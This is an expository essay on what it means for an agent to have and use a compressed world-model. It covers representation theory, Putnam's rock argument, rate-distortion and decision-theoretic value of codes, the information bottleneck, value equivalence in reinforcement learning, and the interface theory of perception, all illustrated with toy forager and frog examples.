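# Usefulness and use of compressed world-models: what it means for an agent to use a model

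## What is a compressed world-model, and what would it be to use one?

A world-model is an internal structure whose states correspond to states of an environment and to how those states change. Researchers attribute world-models to people, to rats that find their way through mazes, and to artificial neural networks, including some that nobody designed to contain one. The modern idea goes back to *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He considered the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought, and suggested that an organism may carry in its head a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions. One of his examples, in an extract that Farnam Street reprints, is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum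 rises and falls very nearly as the water does at a given place.

The tide predictor also compresses, meaning that it keeps fewer distinctions than exist in the thing it models. It tracks the height of the water but not the waves, the salt or the fish. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which needs only its position on a floor plan to steer through a complicated living room. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), a large network first learned a "compressed spatial and temporal representation of the environment", and a much smaller controller network then learned to perform a task with it. The model and the part that uses it are easy to identify in that design, but not in brains or most neural networks. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that even the term "world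 model" lacks a precise definition.

World-models are one kind of representation, and philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as ink on paper or a pattern of neural firing. The content is how that state represents the world as being, and it can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* puts the idea more generally, describing a representation as an object with semantic properties, such as reference or truth-conditions. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* explains the difference between vehicle and content with an adding machine, in which two physical states that stand for 2 and 3 cause a third that stands for 5. The physical states are the vehicles, which do all the causing, and the numbers are the content.

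Misrepresentation occurs when a representation's content does not match the world. Suppose a state in an observer's brain means *cat*, and a large rat triggers it on a dark night. The observer then misrepresents the rat as a cat. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight but, like other mere traces, cannot misrepresent it.

### Informative, useful, used

Saying that an animal or machine "has a model" of something can mean at least three things. It can mean that some internal state is informative, which is to say that the state varies with a feature of the world, so knowing the state would let someone guess the feature better than chance. It can mean that the state is useful, because it could help the agent do better at some goal. Or it can mean that the agent uses the state, so that some process acts on the state in a way that depends on what it represents.

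In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a brain state being informative and being useful. For a rat searching a maze for food, detailed information about the texture of the walls does not help it find the way, so a brain state that carries this information is informative but useless for that task. If the rat wants to climb out, the same state becomes useful. They also add a condition on format. The signals that leave the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, which matters for many of an animal's goals, but extracting it takes a good deal of further processing.

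People confuse these claims partly because they use one word, "representation", for all of them. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, a group of researchers observe that the word can mean anything from a correlation between a neuron's firing and some stimulus to a full model that the brain can consult when the thing modelled is absent. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster. Some said that they think about representations in a more demanding sense than the one they use in their publications, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and its respondents were self-selected, but this is the pattern one would expect if use is harder to measure than correlation.

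In a toy case that makes the differences exact, a forager lives among four equally common kinds of fruit: red and edible, red and toxic, green and edible, and green and toxic. Half of the fruits of each colour are edible, so colour is independent of edibility. The forager can detect both features when it inspects a fruit, but it can store only one bit (a 0 or 1) about each fruit, and it must later decide whether to eat the fruit using only that bit. Telling all four kinds apart would take two bits, so the forager has to compress.

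There are seven ways to sort four kinds of fruit into two groups. Four of them separate one kind from the other three, and a bit that records such a split carries about 0.81 bits of information about the fruit. The other three are even splits: by colour, by edibility, and by an odd rule that groups red-edible with green-toxic. Each of these carries exactly one bit, the most that the store can hold. Although the colour bit and the edibility bit carry equal information, the edibility bit lets the forager eat every edible fruit and leave every toxic one, while the colour bit leaves the chance that a fruit is edible at one half. Information theory and decision theory offer ways to measure this difference. A forager gathering fruit for red dye would need the colour bit instead.

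So far this is all about usefulness. A forager could store the edibility bit without a single mistake and then eat whatever lay nearest.

A map can also be useful without being used. Suppose a hiker crosses a moor with an accurate map in her rucksack and never takes it out. The map is useful because consulting it would lead her to the footbridge, but she would have walked the same route with a blank sheet in its place. Li and colleagues describe a neural network in which one part of the internal state contains a world-model, but the layers that compute the output read only the other part. They do not think this far-fetched, because when the internal state has many dimensions, a simple formula may well extract some simple aspect of the world from it, whether or not the network uses that aspect.

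A second hiker has a misprinted map that shows the footbridge a mile downstream of its real position. This hiker checks the map at every fork and ends up at deep water. If the map had shown the bridge upstream, the hiker would have gone upstream. Because the hiker's route depends on what the map shows, the hiker is using the map in the full sense, unlike someone who burns it to light a fire. But the hiker is worse off than with no map, if they would otherwise have followed the path to the bridge.

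The fault can also lie with the consumer, the system that takes the representation as input and acts on it. Imagine a forager whose edibility bit is always correct but whose wiring is crossed, so that it eats exactly the fruits it has recorded as toxic. Baker and colleagues give a human example of this kind of error, which they call misuse. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right. The visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as before, and the error arises in how that information guides the hand. We therefore can't tell from a bad outcome alone whether an agent has a bad model or uses a good one badly.

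### Why correspondence is not enough

The states of a structure can very easily line up with the states of the world. This makes it difficult to define a model by that correspondence alone and leave the rest to experiment, without a theory of what it means to use a model.

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that consists of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the steps, using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam argued that the rock's total physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep acting on it. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own set of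 physical states, s1 to s7. We can group s1, s3, s5 and s7 together as state *a*, and s2, s4 and s6 as state *b*. Over the seven minutes the rock then goes through *abababa*, matching the automaton's ABABABA. Other groupings will match the rock to any other finite-state automaton.

The same method turns the rock into a model of fruit. If the forager meets seven fruits, one a minute, and the first, second and fifth are edible, we can label the rock's states during those three minutes "edible" and its states during the other four "toxic". The rock's states then correspond perfectly to the edibility of all seven fruits, and under another grouping they correspond to the fruits' colour.

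Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same formal structure as WordStar, an early word-processing program, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. A big enough wall is running every program, including any that a brain runs. Searle conceded that a tighter definition could probably block this result, but he did not think it would answer his deeper complaint that a physical state is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one, whereas hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks about them.

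Chalmers replied to Putnam that matching an automaton on one occasion is not enough to implement it. The rock would have to pass from *a* to *b* however it came to be in *a*, and it would also have to make the right transitions in situations that did not arise. In the fruit example, whoever grouped the rock's states already knew which fruits were edible. The rock's states don't even carry information about edibility, because the rock would have been in the same state if the third fruit had been edible. Nor does the grouping help predict whether the eighth fruit is edible.

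We could respond by requiring the match to hold in situations that did not arise, but Chalmers showed that this requirement achieves little by itself. If the rock also has a clock, meaning a part that steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays where someone sets it, then Putnam's conclusion still holds for every automaton without inputs. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial supplies spare states for the transitions that the actual run left out. Inputs help, but less than one would expect, because a device that has a dial and records everything it receives implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Such a device that answers zero to any number would therefore also count as one that tests the number for primality and then answers zero regardless. Chalmers's remedy is to require that the states have separate parts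 that can vary independently and that affect one another as the formal description specifies. Few physical systems satisfy a complex description of that sort. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories designed to escape Putnam's and Searle's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker version of it.

The problem has since appeared in work on neural networks, where researchers can test it. A common way to show that a network carries out an algorithm is to find a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that interventions on the one have the same effects as interventions on the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also tried this on a language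 task, identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. They found maps that matched networks with random, untrained weights to the algorithm with 100% accuracy, although those networks cannot do the task. Testing what would happen if things were different therefore does not rule out false matches when the map is unrestricted, since these tests already used interventions.

Li and colleagues therefore restrict the maps. In their definition, *w* is a state of the world, α is observation (the robot's camera), *f* is the network's early layers, *g* is a way of reading the internal state, and φ is the simplification that turns a living room into a position on a floor plan. The network contains a world-model if φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*(α(*w*))), meaning that simplifying the world directly gives the same result as observing it and reading the network's internal state. Both φ and *g* must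 come from classes of simple functions that the researcher names in advance. Otherwise one could choose any *g* and call its output the model. For *g*, "simple" often means linear. For φ, where the world has no tidy mathematical description, Li and colleagues fall back on functions that a person can understand, and admit that this is vague.

Sutter and colleagues accept that linear maps avoid the trivial result, but they see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy once nonlinear maps are allowed. Still, they find that a perfect match requires a less complex map as training goes on, which suggests that the map's simplicity measures something about the network.

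Even a simple, robust correspondence is not enough for representation. Egan points out that similarity is symmetric. A moor resembles its map as much as the map resembles the moor, but only the map represents the other. She concludes that an account based on similarity also needs "something like use".

We can judge a model's usefulness only relative to a goal. The colour bit, for example, is worthless for eating but ideal for dye. It is not obvious where the goals of a rat or a network come from, or who or what the user is. Baker and colleagues allow that the user may be a whole mouse, a brain area that takes input from another, or even an outsider, as when a bird feigns injury to exploit a predator's representation of it as easy prey. It is also unclear who decides what a state represents. Egan holds that theorists settle the content of a frog's visual state partly by what they want to explain.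 They take it to represent *fly* when explaining the frog's place in its environment, and *small dark moving thing* when explaining how its eyes work. *Computation in Context* (2024) agrees that a system computes only relative to some scheme for labelling its states, but argues that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing one scheme over another. If there are such grounds for the forager's bit, we should be able to use them to determine whether it stood for edibility before anyone interpreted it.

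## When is a compression useful?

The forager's colour bit and its edibility bit carry the same amount of information, but only the edibility bit helps it choose food. We need one measure for the information a code carries and another for how much the code improves an agent's choices.

Let X be the kind of fruit and M the message that the forager stores about it. The entropy of X, written H(X), is roughly the average number of yes/no questions that someone would have to ask to find out the kind. With four equally common kinds it is 2 bits. The mutual information between fruit and message is the amount by which the message reduces this uncertainty:

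I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

Here H(X|M) is the average uncertainty about the fruit that remains after reading the message. The colour bit and the edibility bit each leave two equally likely kinds of fruit, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so each has a mutual information of 2 − 1 = 1 bit with the fruit. The formula depends only on probabilities, so it gives information about poison the same weight as information about colour.

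### Bits against errors

Compression usually loses something, and some losses matter more than others. Rate-distortion theory, which D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, trace to a 1959 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, handles this with a distortion measure. This is a rule d(x, x̂) that says how bad it is to represent x as x̂. The rate-distortion function is then

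R(D) = min I(X;M), over all codes with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

A code consists of an encoder, which turns the fruit X into a message M (perhaps with some randomness), and a decoder, which turns the message into an estimate X̂ of the fruit. E[d(X, X̂)] is the average distortion, and D is the most we will accept. The "min" is taken over the codes that stay within D, so R(D) is the least information, in bits per fruit, that the messages of such a code can carry about the fruit. *Decision, Inference, and Information* notes that R(D) never rises as D grows and that the curve is convex. Convexity means that the lower the distortion already is, the more bits it takes to reduce it further by the same amount.

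Suppose we count an error of 1 whenever the forager misjudges whether a fruit is edible, and 0 otherwise. For error rates up to one half, R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. Perfect judgement requires 1 bit per fruit, a 10% error rate requires 0.53 bits, and a 50% error rate requires none, because guessing achieves it. If we keep the same fruits and change only d, so that every confusion between the four kinds counts as an error, perfect judgement requires 2 bits per fruit and a 10% error rate requires 1.37.

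Codes can generally approach the limit R(D) only by compressing long runs of items together. If every confusion counts as an error, one bit per fruit could in theory bring the error rate down to about 19%. But a forager that stores a separate bit for each fruit can't get below 50%, because one bit can specify at most two of the four kinds. A real animal or network may therefore do much worse than R(D) allows.

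### What a code is worth

Decision theory measures the help directly. The value of a code is the expected utility of choosing with it, minus the best expected utility without it:

V(M) = Σ p(m) max E[u(a, X) | m] − max E[u(a, X)]

Here *a* is an action, u(a, x) is its utility when the fruit is x, and each "max" means the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The sum runs over the possible messages *m*, each weighted by its probability p(m).

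Suppose the forager gets +1 for eating an edible fruit, −1 for eating a toxic one, and 0 for leaving a fruit alone. Without a message, eating everything earns 0 on average, and so does leaving everything. With the edibility bit, the forager eats only the edible half of the fruits and earns an average of 0.5 per fruit, so the bit is worth 0.5. The colour bit is worth 0 because the chance that a fruit is edible is still one half once the forager knows its colour. Storing both bits is worth 0.5, the same as storing the edibility bit alone.

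If the forager instead has to sort the fruits into a red basket and a green one, with +1 for the right basket and −1 for the wrong one, guessing earns 0 on average. With the colour bit, the forager puts every fruit in the right basket, so that bit is worth 1. The edibility bit is worth nothing in this task.

| What the forager stores | Information (bits) | Value for eating | Value for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
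| Edibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd rule (red-edible with green-toxic) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One kind against the other three | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Edibility and colour | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A bit that marks only the red edible fruits carries less information than the colour bit, but it is worth more for eating, because the forager can eat that quarter of the fruits and leave the others. Values also do not simply add up. Colour and the odd rule are each worthless for eating on their own, but a forager that stores both can work out whether a fruit is edible, so the pair is worth 0.5.

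A compression's usefulness depends on the stakes as well as the question. Suppose the edibility bit is wrong for 10% of fruits. When it reads "edible", eating earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and since it reads "edible" half the time, the bit is worth 0.4. If eating a toxic fruit loses 10 instead of 1, eating when the bit reads "edible" earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average. The forager then does better to leave every fruit, so the bit is worth nothing, although it carries as much information as before.

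V(M) is never negative, because an agent that chooses well can ignore a message that doesn't help. But the forager with crossed wires chooses badly. It eats exactly the fruits it has recorded as toxic, so it earns −0.5 with a bit whose value is +0.5. V(M) therefore measures how much an agent could gain from a code by choosing well, regardless of how it actually uses the code.

We can join the two measures by defining distortion as lost utility, which is the utility of the best action for a fruit minus the utility of the action the forager takes. In the original eating task, leaving an edible fruit and eating a toxic one each lose 1 unit of utility, so this is the same as counting misjudgements of edibility. R(D) is then the minimum number of bits per fruit needed for a given level of success. To average 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, the forager needs at least 0.53 bits per fruit.

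### Are representations sweet spots?

Some rate-distortion curves have a sweet spot, a point beyond which extra bits become much less useful. Martínez (2018) proposes in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* that a signal is a representation if the curve has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a coding strategy that operates near it.

The example comes from vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes leave out nearly everything about how the predator is approaching. Martínez's model has two kinds of predator, each a cluster of five properties. One property in each cluster is present half the time, and the other four copy it with 95% reliability. The distortion is the share of the ten properties that the receiver gets wrong, which is half when it has no information. Recording all ten perfectly takes about 4.3 bits, but the first 2 bits reduce the distortion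 to about 4%.

The best strategy at 2 bits is to give each kind of predator one bit and set it by majority vote among that predator's five properties. The receiver assumes a typical specimen with all five properties if the bit is 1, and none of the properties if it is 0. We can naturally describe such a bit as representing the predator, and Martínez thinks our talk of representations tracks situations like this one. A single coin toss, by contrast, has a smooth curve with no sweet spot, as does the two-predator world if the animal cares about only one property.

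This last result is a problem for defining usefulness by sweet spots. When the forager only wants to eat, it only has to tell edible from toxic, and the two are equally likely. The edibility bit then doesn't count as a representation, although no other single bit is more useful. Martínez could accept this, because the proposal is about when calling something a representation explains anything, and many theorists think it explains nothing when an animal merely tracks one cue.

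The model also gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that a single cue isn't enough. A code that reads one of the copies in each cluster gets nearly 7% of the properties wrong, clearly worse than the majority vote. But a code that reads only the property the others are copied from gets about 4% wrong, which is practically as good as the vote. Reliability here depends on which cue the code reads, and pooling many cues is just one way to achieve it.

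A later paper, *The information-processing perspective on representation* (Martínez 2025), defends two broader theses. The first, Transmission, is that representations are primarily vehicles for carrying information for its own sake, and not just states that happen to correlate with something. The second is that representations strike an efficient balance between low rate, low distortion, and low computational complexity in the encoders and decoders. The best possible balances form a surface on which reducing any one of these three quantities raises another.

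Format matters because it affects how complex a decoder must be to read the information. Decimal 37 and binary 100101 are the same number, but its powers of ten are much easier to read from the decimal form. Similarly, the signals leaving the retina already contain an object's identity, but in a form that is hard to read. Processing a signal can never add information about its source, a result called the data-processing inequality, so according to Martínez, the later stages of vision contribute a format that a simple decoder can read. Engineers also face a trade-off between encoder and decoder complexity. *Balancing the Encoder and Decoder Complexity in Image Compression for Classification* reports experiments in which a more powerful encoder gave better accuracy for a given rate.

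Martínez treats efficiency as evidence of purpose. Almost any two causally connected things share some information, so a correlation between a neuron and the world may be a by-product. A signal that carries nearly as much relevant information as its limited rate allows is much harder to produce by accident. One of his examples is ganglion cells in the retina. According to Palmer and colleagues, these cells appear to come close to this limit for information that helps predict the future.

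A system is efficient only relative to a distortion measure. If we can choose any measure, every information-processing system is efficient under some measure. Martínez acknowledges this problem and prefers to let natural selection or some other form of reinforcement determine the measure. That makes his account a version of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive a representation's content from the functions it was selected to perform.

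The account also fits signals better than it fits models. A cognitive map is not sent from a sender to a receiver, and Martínez classes maps, memories and generative models as parts of the encoders and decoders, subordinate to the signals these produce. This reverses the common view that the map is the clearest case of a representation. The account is hard to apply in practice too, because researchers have no agreed measure of complexity that they can use on brains. They use rules of thumb, such as counting a model's free parameters, and so can rarely say exactly how near the surface a system lies.

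Finally, a compression can be useful without being efficient. A forager that stores both colour and edibility when it only needs to eat wastes half of its memory, but it eats just as well as one that stores only edibility.

### Keeping only what is relevant

The information bottleneck replaces the distortion measure with a variable of interest. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (2000), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed it as a way to extract the information that one variable, X, carries about another, Y. The encoder should make the following quantity as small as possible:

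I(X;M) − β I(M;Y)

The method minimises I(X;M) − βI(M;Y), where I(X;M) is the information the message M contains about X, I(M;Y) is the information it contains about Y, and β sets how many bits we are willing to store for each bit about Y. Suppose Y is edibility and β is 2. Storing the edibility bit scores 1 − 2 = −1, storing the colour bit scores 1 − 0 = 1, and storing nothing scores 0, so the method keeps edibility and discards colour.

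Choosing Y determines what matters, and the form of the score determines how bad each error is, even if nobody states this explicitly. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) explains that an intuition about relevance originally motivated the use of mutual information here, and that a connection with ordinary compression under "logarithmic loss" appeared later. Logarithmic loss is a distortion measure that penalizes a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants good forecasts, but it ignores the stakes. The edibility bit that is wrong 10% of the time gets the same score whether eating a toxic fruit does the forager 1 or 10 units of harm.

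Researchers have applied the method to neurons in the fly's visual system and to deep learning, where they treat each layer of a network as a bottleneck. The use in deep learning is disputed. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites a 2019 objection by Saxe and colleagues that the main results supporting this use depended on a particular set-up and do not hold in general.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, we can judge a model by the plans it supports. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function gives the reward the agent can expect from each state onward. Many agents plan with Bellman updates, which set a state's new value to the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, usually discounted for delay. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues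 (2020) call two models value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if both models yield the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Such a model can be badly wrong about the world. Suppose a path leads to a northern clearing with probability 0.8 and to a southern one with probability 0.2, and each clearing is worth 3 to the forager. If we ignore immediate rewards and discounts, the path is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3. A model with the two probabilities reversed also gives 3, as does a simpler model that merges the clearings into one. But if we add a function on which the northern clearing is worth 3 and the southern one 0, the true update is 2.4, the reversed model gives 0.6, and the merged model cannot assign the clearings different values. If we also add, for every place, a function that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, only a model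 with the true probabilities will match the true update for every function.

Grimm and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited resources should devote them to what it needs for planning, and argue that this principle underlies several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this approach with classical methods of learning a model, which ignore the model's eventual use and may therefore model irrelevant aspects of the environment. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) brings the idea back to rate-distortion theory by measuring distortion in terms of value. It proves that the average gap between the best achievable value in the true environment and in the compressed model is at most H√D, where H is the number of steps in an episode and D is the permitted distortion. To halve this bound, a designer has to cut D to a quarter.

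### The smallest model for an unknown goal

Sometimes the person who builds a model does not know what goal it will serve. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) consider someone who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. The simulation should be as small as possible, but the agent must not be able to distinguish it from a full one, whatever the agent's goals and abilities. A simulation for a simple robot can leave out quantum effects and places the robot will never reach. Rosas and colleagues wanted to find out how much a simulation can leave out.

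They start from the agent's interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. The outcomes are what the agent observes, including any rewards. A world-model, in their sense, is a set of states and rules for how those states change, which together generate the interface. The mathematics covers models of the outside world and models of an agent's beliefs about it.

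One way to shrink a model, known as bisimulation, is to merge states that behave alike. Two states qualify if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of outcomes and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. Suppose a forager checks a tree daily, and the tree drops one fruit every third day whatever the forager does. A complete record of the visits would grow forever. But once the forager has seen one fruit fall, its predictions depend only on whether the latest fruit fell today, yesterday or the day before, so every possible record from then on can be merged into one of three states.

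Rosas and colleagues call the model formed by grouping histories by their predictions the ε-transducer. They prove that it is the smallest predictive model of an interface among those whose states contain only information from the past. Any other predictive model reduces to it by bisimulation. So if two agents with the same interface both predict perfectly, their beliefs reduce to the same set of states, even if they describe the world in quite different terms. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, had already connected the information bottleneck with computational mechanics, the field the ε-transducer comes from.

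A designer who doesn't need the model to be predictive can sometimes make it smaller. Merging identical states leaves some redundancy, and the general way to remove it is to allow "probabilities" below zero. The resulting model still gives correct probabilities for outcomes, but nobody can simulate its states one after another or interpret them. Other models run backwards, which helps trace a bad outcome to its origin, but not every interface allows this. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world-model is best in every desirable respect.

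The ε-transducer has to serve every goal that an agent could pursue through the interface, so it keeps every distinction that could affect what the agent will observe. A model for a forager that sees colours must keep track of colours, even if the forager only ever wants to eat. The model's size also depends on which interface someone chooses, and a colour-blind forager would need a smaller model. These results require the model to reproduce the interface perfectly. Rosas and colleagues leave models with small errors, including rate-distortion trade-offs, to future work.

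### What networks keep when space is short

In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) examined which distinctions a network loses first when it learns under a tight information limit. They trained beta variational autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The researchers could set the capacity, which is how much information passes from the encoder to the decoder. Each of the 200,000 images was 13 by 13 pixels and showed one vertical "corridor" in the upper half and another in the lower half, each in one of 13 positions. Specifying both positions exactly takes about 7.4 bits, and the capacities ranged from 0.3 to 10 nats, or roughly 0.4 to 14 bits.

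At the highest capacity, the network recorded each corridor's position as a single number that varied smoothly. At the lowest, it grouped similar images around four prototypes, in which each corridor was either on the left or on the right. D'Amato and colleagues then made images with the lower corridor in the left half or the centre ten times as common as the others. With little capacity, the network no longer recorded the lower corridor's position in the rarer images and reconstructed them with that corridor on the left.

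In a second experiment, they trained the network to answer questions about the images while it learned to rebuild them. One question was whether the upper corridor stood to the right of the lower one. With ample capacity, the network rearranged its code so that a single number encoded the answer, and it used another to rebuild the image more faithfully. With the least capacity, the network kept only the number that encoded the answer, and the images fell into two clusters, one for each answer.

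Harder tasks needed more capacity. On the task of sorting images into 25 classes by the rough positions of both corridors, the network with the least capacity distinguished only 9 classes and lumped the rest together. Reaching an accuracy score of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) took 10 nats on this task, compared with 0.3 nats on two of the yes/no tasks. A network trained on four tasks at once learned all of them at high capacity, but only two at the lowest.

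These networks allocate bits according to how common an item is and how much it matters to the task, roughly as Bates and Jacobs (2020) describe engineers doing deliberately. The evidence comes from simple images that D'Amato and colleagues designed to vary in only two ways, and they did not test whether brains distort representations for the same reasons. Every network also had to reconstruct its images, so the results may not carry over to methods that don't require this, such as the information bottleneck.

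### More tasks, more bits

Mutual information can't distinguish a useful code from a useless one because it is defined without a standard of success. Every measure that can distinguish them takes a standard as an input: a distortion measure for R(D), a utility function for V(M), a variable of interest for the bottleneck, and a set of policies and functions for value equivalence. Even the ε-transducer needs a list of actions and outcomes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* instead estimates a distortion measure from behaviour, using the mistakes that people and machines make when they classify images. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the mistakes result from optimal compression, so it can't also be evidence that the compression is optimal. Finding a legitimate source for a standard of usefulness is a separate problem.

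Once we have a standard, we can work out how many bits are needed to meet it. Suppose the forager has to store its message before it learns whether it must eat the fruits or sort them, and that the two tasks are equally likely. The edibility bit is then worth 0.25 on average, the colour bit 0.5, and the two together 0.75. One bit is enough for either task alone, but no one-bit code is enough to get everything right in both.

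More generally, for an agent to perform as well with a code as it would knowing the full state of the world, the code must distinguish two states whenever some task has no single action that is best in both. Adding a task can require more distinctions but never fewer. Sometimes it requires no new ones. For example, a forager that must also feed a companion with the same digestion can keep using the edibility bit. But if the tasks together depend on ten independent yes/no features, each as likely to be present as absent, the forager needs ten bits, even if it only ever faces one task at a time. If every difference between states matters to some task, the code cannot safely discard anything.

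## Must a useful model be accurate?

We can measure how much a code helps an agent without asking whether it describes the world correctly. Many scientists assume that, at least in animals, useful perception is also accurate. An animal that sees where a cliff edge is can avoid walking off it, so natural selection should favour accurate perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and several co-authors argue that natural selection does not favour accuracy.

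The interface theory of perception compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets someone delete a file without knowing anything about the voltages in the machine, and the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. Hoffman and Prakash (2014), in *Objects of consciousness*, hold that when an animal sees a lion, something in the world triggers the experience but almost surely does not resemble a lion. They think the same of physical objects in general, and of space and time. Mark et al. (2010) note that an interface reduces the information an animal needs, and so the time and energy it spends gathering it.

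The formal arguments depend on the definition of "veridical", or accurate, perception. Hoffman's side calls perception veridical if it preserves the structure of the part of the world it covers. For example, loudness perception is veridical if greater sound amplitudes always produce louder experiences. Veridical perception can leave things out, as human eyes do with most wavelengths of light, but it can't scramble the order of what it includes.

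### Four amounts of salt

Suppose each pool contains 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt, all equally common. A frog that lays its eggs in these pools gets payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 0 respectively, because too little or too much salt kills the eggs. The frog inspects two random pools and picks one, but it can perceive only two categories of saltiness. Choosing blindly would earn it 0.5 on average.

A frog that sorts pools into low salt (1 and 2) and high salt (3 and 4) preserves the order of the amounts. But each category contains one good amount and one bad one, so the frog still earns 0.5, no more than it would without perceiving salt. A frog that sorts good (2 and 3) from bad (1 and 4) finds a good pool unless both pools are bad, so it earns 0.75. Knowing the exact amounts would not improve on this, even though the second frog can't tell whether a bad pool has more or less salt than a good one.

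Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. They agree that a perceiver that preserves the order of amounts wins if payoffs rise with the amount. But they think payoffs that peak in the middle are common, because living things must keep quantities such as oxygen and blood glucose within narrow limits.

The order-preserving frog does badly partly because of where it divides the amounts. If it separates amount 1 from the other three, it earns 0.625. With three ordered categories (1, then 2 and 3, then 4), it earns the full 0.75, provided it can choose the middle one. So a peaked payoff penalises order-preserving perception only when the frog has too few categories or can't use them well.

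Prakash, Fields and colleagues also make a more general argument. They count every possible assignment of payoffs to world states that reaches the top payoff at least once. With ten amounts and two possible payoffs, there are 1,023 such assignments, and only 19 preserve order, meaning that the payoff never switches between rising and falling as the amount increases. This share falls toward zero as the number of world states grows. They prove similar results for three other kinds of structure, including the one that underlies rotations, and conclude that the probability of veridical perception is zero.

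This counts every assignment of payoffs as equally likely, although in most of them the payoff jumps up and down between neighbouring amounts. Prakash and colleagues defend the equal weighting as the standard unbiased choice, and say that anyone who prefers another must explain why natural selection would require it. But slightly saltier water usually has nearly the same effect on an egg, which is a physical reason to expect smoother payoffs.

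### What the theorem compares

A separate result, the "fitness beats truth" theorem, appears in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021). The theorem assumes a set of world states *w* with known probabilities, and a fixed perceptual map that turns each world state into one of a limited number of sensory states *x*, perhaps with some noise. A fitness function *f* gives the payoff of each world state for a particular organism, in a particular condition, taking a particular kind of action. The organism knows the probabilities, the map and the fitness function, but observes only the sensory states of its options.

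An organism with the "truth" strategy works out the most probable world state behind each sensory state. It then picks the option whose most probable world state has the highest payoff. An organism with the "fitness-only" strategy averages over every world state that could lie behind a sensory state:

F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w|x)

It picks the option with the highest average.

Their example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The food worth 20 makes up a seventh of the supply, and the others three sevenths each. The organism perceives each food through one of two stimuli, say two smells. Given the first smell, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, in that order. Given the second, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth strategy treats the first smell as the food worth 4 and the second as the food worth 3, so it picks the first smell and earns 5 on average. The fitness-only strategy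 picks the second smell and earns 6.6 on average, because one time in five it gets the food worth 20.

The truth strategy loses here because it uses only its best guess. An organism with accurate beliefs about all the probabilities, and a sensible way of acting on them, would also pick the second smell. Calculating the averages in the fitness-only strategy also requires those probabilities. The example therefore shows that acting on a single best guess can reduce fitness when the stakes are uneven, not that accuracy reduces fitness.

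*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents its theorem as conditional on the assumption that perception infers states of the objective world. Hoffman's side rejects this assumption and thinks the inference takes place among the organism's own perceptual representations.

The theorem also puts a number on how often fitness wins. Let |X| be the number of sensory states. Across all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates, and so eventually takes over a large population, is at least

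(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

The bound is 1/3 for four sensory states, 7/9 for ten, and about 0.98 for a hundred. It is zero for three and negative for two, so it is uninformative for a perceiver with two categories, like the frog.

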